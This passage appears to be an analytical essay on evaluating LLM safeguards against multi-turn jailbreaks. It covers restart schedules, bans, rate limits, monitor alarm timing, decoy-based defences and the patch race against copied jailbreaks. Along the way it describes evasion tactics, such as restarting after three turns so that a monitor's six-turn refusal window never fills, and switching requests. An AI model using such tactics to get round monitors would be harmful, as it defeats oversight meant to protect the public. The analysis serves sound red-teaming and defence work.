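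*Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help whenever the distribution of times has a long tail. For processes that move in discrete steps, as conversations do, *Using Restart Sequences to Determine Beneficial First Passage Under Restart* (2022) shows that if any restart schedule helps, the best is to restart after the same number of steps every time. An attacker who doesn't know the distribution can still use a standard strategy, described by Lorenz, of slowly lengthening the attempts, which takes only a logarithmic factor longer than the best schedule.

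If the hazard falls because easy requests break first, restarting a hard request won't make it easier, so the attacker has to switch to another one. In the running example, an attacker who moves to a random request after every three turns needs 5.2 turns on average without the safeguard and 9 with it. An attacker who stays with each request for all ten turns needs 5.9 without it and 25.3 with it. Switching early cuts the safeguard's advantage from more than fourfold to less than twofold. A tester who wants to know how long a system holds out should therefore let the attacker restart, and count every message.

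### What bans and rate limits add

Both of these tricks are easy only if new sessions are easy to start. In the race with a 0.2 chance of detection, suppose each detection gets the attacker's account banned and the attacker keeps opening new ones. The average number of bans before a success is 1/*W* − 1, which is 0.5 without the safeguard and 1.8 with it. If a new account takes a minute to open, the difference is negligible. If it takes a week because the provider checks identities, the bans add about 3 days without the safeguard and 13 with it.

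Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring bans by the time they add to an attack. In their evaluation of a hypothetical developer, the red team isn't actually banned, because constant bans would leave it less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, the system notifies the testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. This is a reasonable way to put turns and bans on one scale, but the paper reports no measured delays.

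A rate limit delays an attack significantly only if the attack needs many messages. With a cap of 50 messages a day, a system with a hazard of 0.1 per message would break on the first day in more than 99% of attacks. At a hazard of 0.001, the average attack would take 20 days. The cap also removes the speed advantage of parallel sessions if it applies to each person rather than to each session or account.

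### How early the alarm comes

To work out whether a real system's monitor will react before an attack succeeds, a tester needs to know how quickly the monitor reacts. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) measure this for a monitor that scores the whole conversation after each turn and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Their main data set has 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight turns. Half are harmful, and each of these is labelled with its onset, the turn at which the attack pattern begins. The other half are harmless and cover the same topics. They set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a validation set, then report false alarms and "time to detect" on a test set.

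The paper defines time to detect as the average number of turns from the alarm to the labelled onset, so a larger number means an earlier alarm, the reverse of what the name suggests. The paper doesn't use this definition consistently. Its discussion of the results counts the turns from the alarm to the end of the session, and a later passage treats an increase in the number as a delay.

| Version of the monitor | False alarms | Turns remaining | Turn of the alarm, if counted back from turn 8 |
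|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.8% | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| Trained to ignore the type of attack | 29.2% | 3.65 | 4.4 |

Counting back from the end of the session is the more plausible reading. For one of the three attack types, the template places onset no later than turn 5 of an eight-turn conversation, so an alarm averaging 3.65 turns before onset would have to sound almost at the first message. On this reading, the second version warns nearly two turns earlier than the basic version, but it also flags about 35 of the 120 harmless test conversations, while the basic version flags one. A monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would have the best possible time to detect, so any report of that measure has to include the false-alarm rate.

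The basic version's low false-alarm rate rose to 42.5% when Mishra and colleagues trained and tested it on paraphrased conversations. With the threshold carried over from the synthetic data, it caught only 21% of 750 attacks written by people. The average time to detection leaves out missed attacks, so a monitor can have an impressive average and still miss most attacks.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the turn of the first harmful reply, not on the onset. An alarm two turns after the onset is early enough if that reply comes at turn 7, but useless if the reply comes at the onset. A tester should record the turns of the alarm and the first compromise in the same live run. These conversations were written in advance, so they can't show how an attacker would respond. One of the monitor's three signals detects refusals becoming rarer over a window of six turns by default, and according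 to the paper it needs a full window after the decline begins. An attacker who restarts after turn 3 would never fill that window.

### Wasting the attacker's effort

Some safeguards lengthen attacks on purpose. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from four language-model agents. One stalls with delays and vague answers, another writes harmless decoys that look like progress, a third analyses the attacker's behaviour, and the fourth coordinates the others. The safeguard is meant for attackers who treat each turn as a separate attempt and reword it after a failure, so their test doesn't cover attacks that build up context gradually.

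The burden on the attacker is the average number of attacker tokens per dialogue. With the new safeguard, it was 199% higher than with five existing defences, or about three times as high, averaged over the comparisons. The attack success rate averaged 3.2% over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and in another 34% of cases the attacker got a decoy. GoalPriority, the best of the older defences, averaged a 4.3% success rate, so the new safeguard mainly adds burden. The new safeguard also wrongly treated 9% of harmless inputs as attacks.

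The burden is hard to interpret because the attack messages come from a prepared data set. A fixed list of messages contains the same number of tokens whatever the system answers, unless some dialogues end early. Li and colleagues say that the older defences cut conversations short and let attackers retry with little effort, which may explain the difference. If so, the older defences' totals should include the tokens from those retries. Tokens per successful attack would be a better measure. A safeguard that triples the tokens per dialogue and halves the success rate multiplies the tokens per successful attack by six.

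Even a large increase in time to compromise can cost an attacker little money. Mishra and colleagues price GPT-4o-mini output at 60 cents per million tokens, so generating an extra 20,000 tokens with that model would cost the attacker just over one cent. The agents also slow each turn to between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds, so keeping an automated attacker busy for an hour takes at least 2,400 turns. The decoys could be worth more than the delay if they persuade attackers that the attack has succeeded and they should stop, but nobody tested that on real attackers.

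### When one success is enough

Delay can count as a security gain because attackers have limited time and money. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on this. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and the developer estimates how long such people are willing to spend on a harmful project. The safeguards matter if they make the project take longer than that. Suppose a project takes four months without AI and one month with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds two weeks, they deter people willing to spend more than a month but less than six weeks. If it adds three months, the model saves the attacker no time.

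By this standard, increasing the time to compromise from 3 turns to 10 is worthless, and even the seven hours an expert needed in AISI's test of biological safeguards would add little to a project of several months. A novice would presumably need much longer, unless someone else had already developed the attack.

That exception is the basis of the opposing view that delay gives defenders a false sense of security, because attackers can copy a successful attack. If one expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search works out to about 25 seconds per person. A copied attack sometimes fails, as in the replays by Jain and colleagues, but whoever is using it can try it again.

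How much copying matters depends on how fast the developer reacts. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies defences that learn from a few observed jailbreaks, and tests them on unseen variants as well, because attackers modify what has worked before. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. If attackers start a new search after each patch and hold nothing in reserve, a working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

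$$\frac{\text{time to patch}}{\text{time to find} + \text{time to patch}}$$

If attackers take seven hours to find a jailbreak and defenders take 24 to patch it, a working jailbreak exists 77% of the time. Either lengthening the search to a week or cutting the patch time to one hour lowers that share to 12.5%. Under these conditions, delay is valuable even if attackers copy every successful jailbreak, because each patch forces someone to search again.

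However, a patch can't recall a reply that the model has already sent, and *Rapid Response* assumes that the developer recognises harmful replies only after sending them. If the reply is a set of instructions for a weapon, the attacker can pass it on without using the model again, so the important measure is the time until any attacker first succeeds. This is the parallel-session problem, with every attacker in the world running a session. Delay helps far more with an agent that handles one company's payments, because each theft needs a new attack and a monitor can freeze the account. It helps least with a model that people can download, because an attacker who runs it at home faces no bans, monitors or patches and pays only for electricity to retry.
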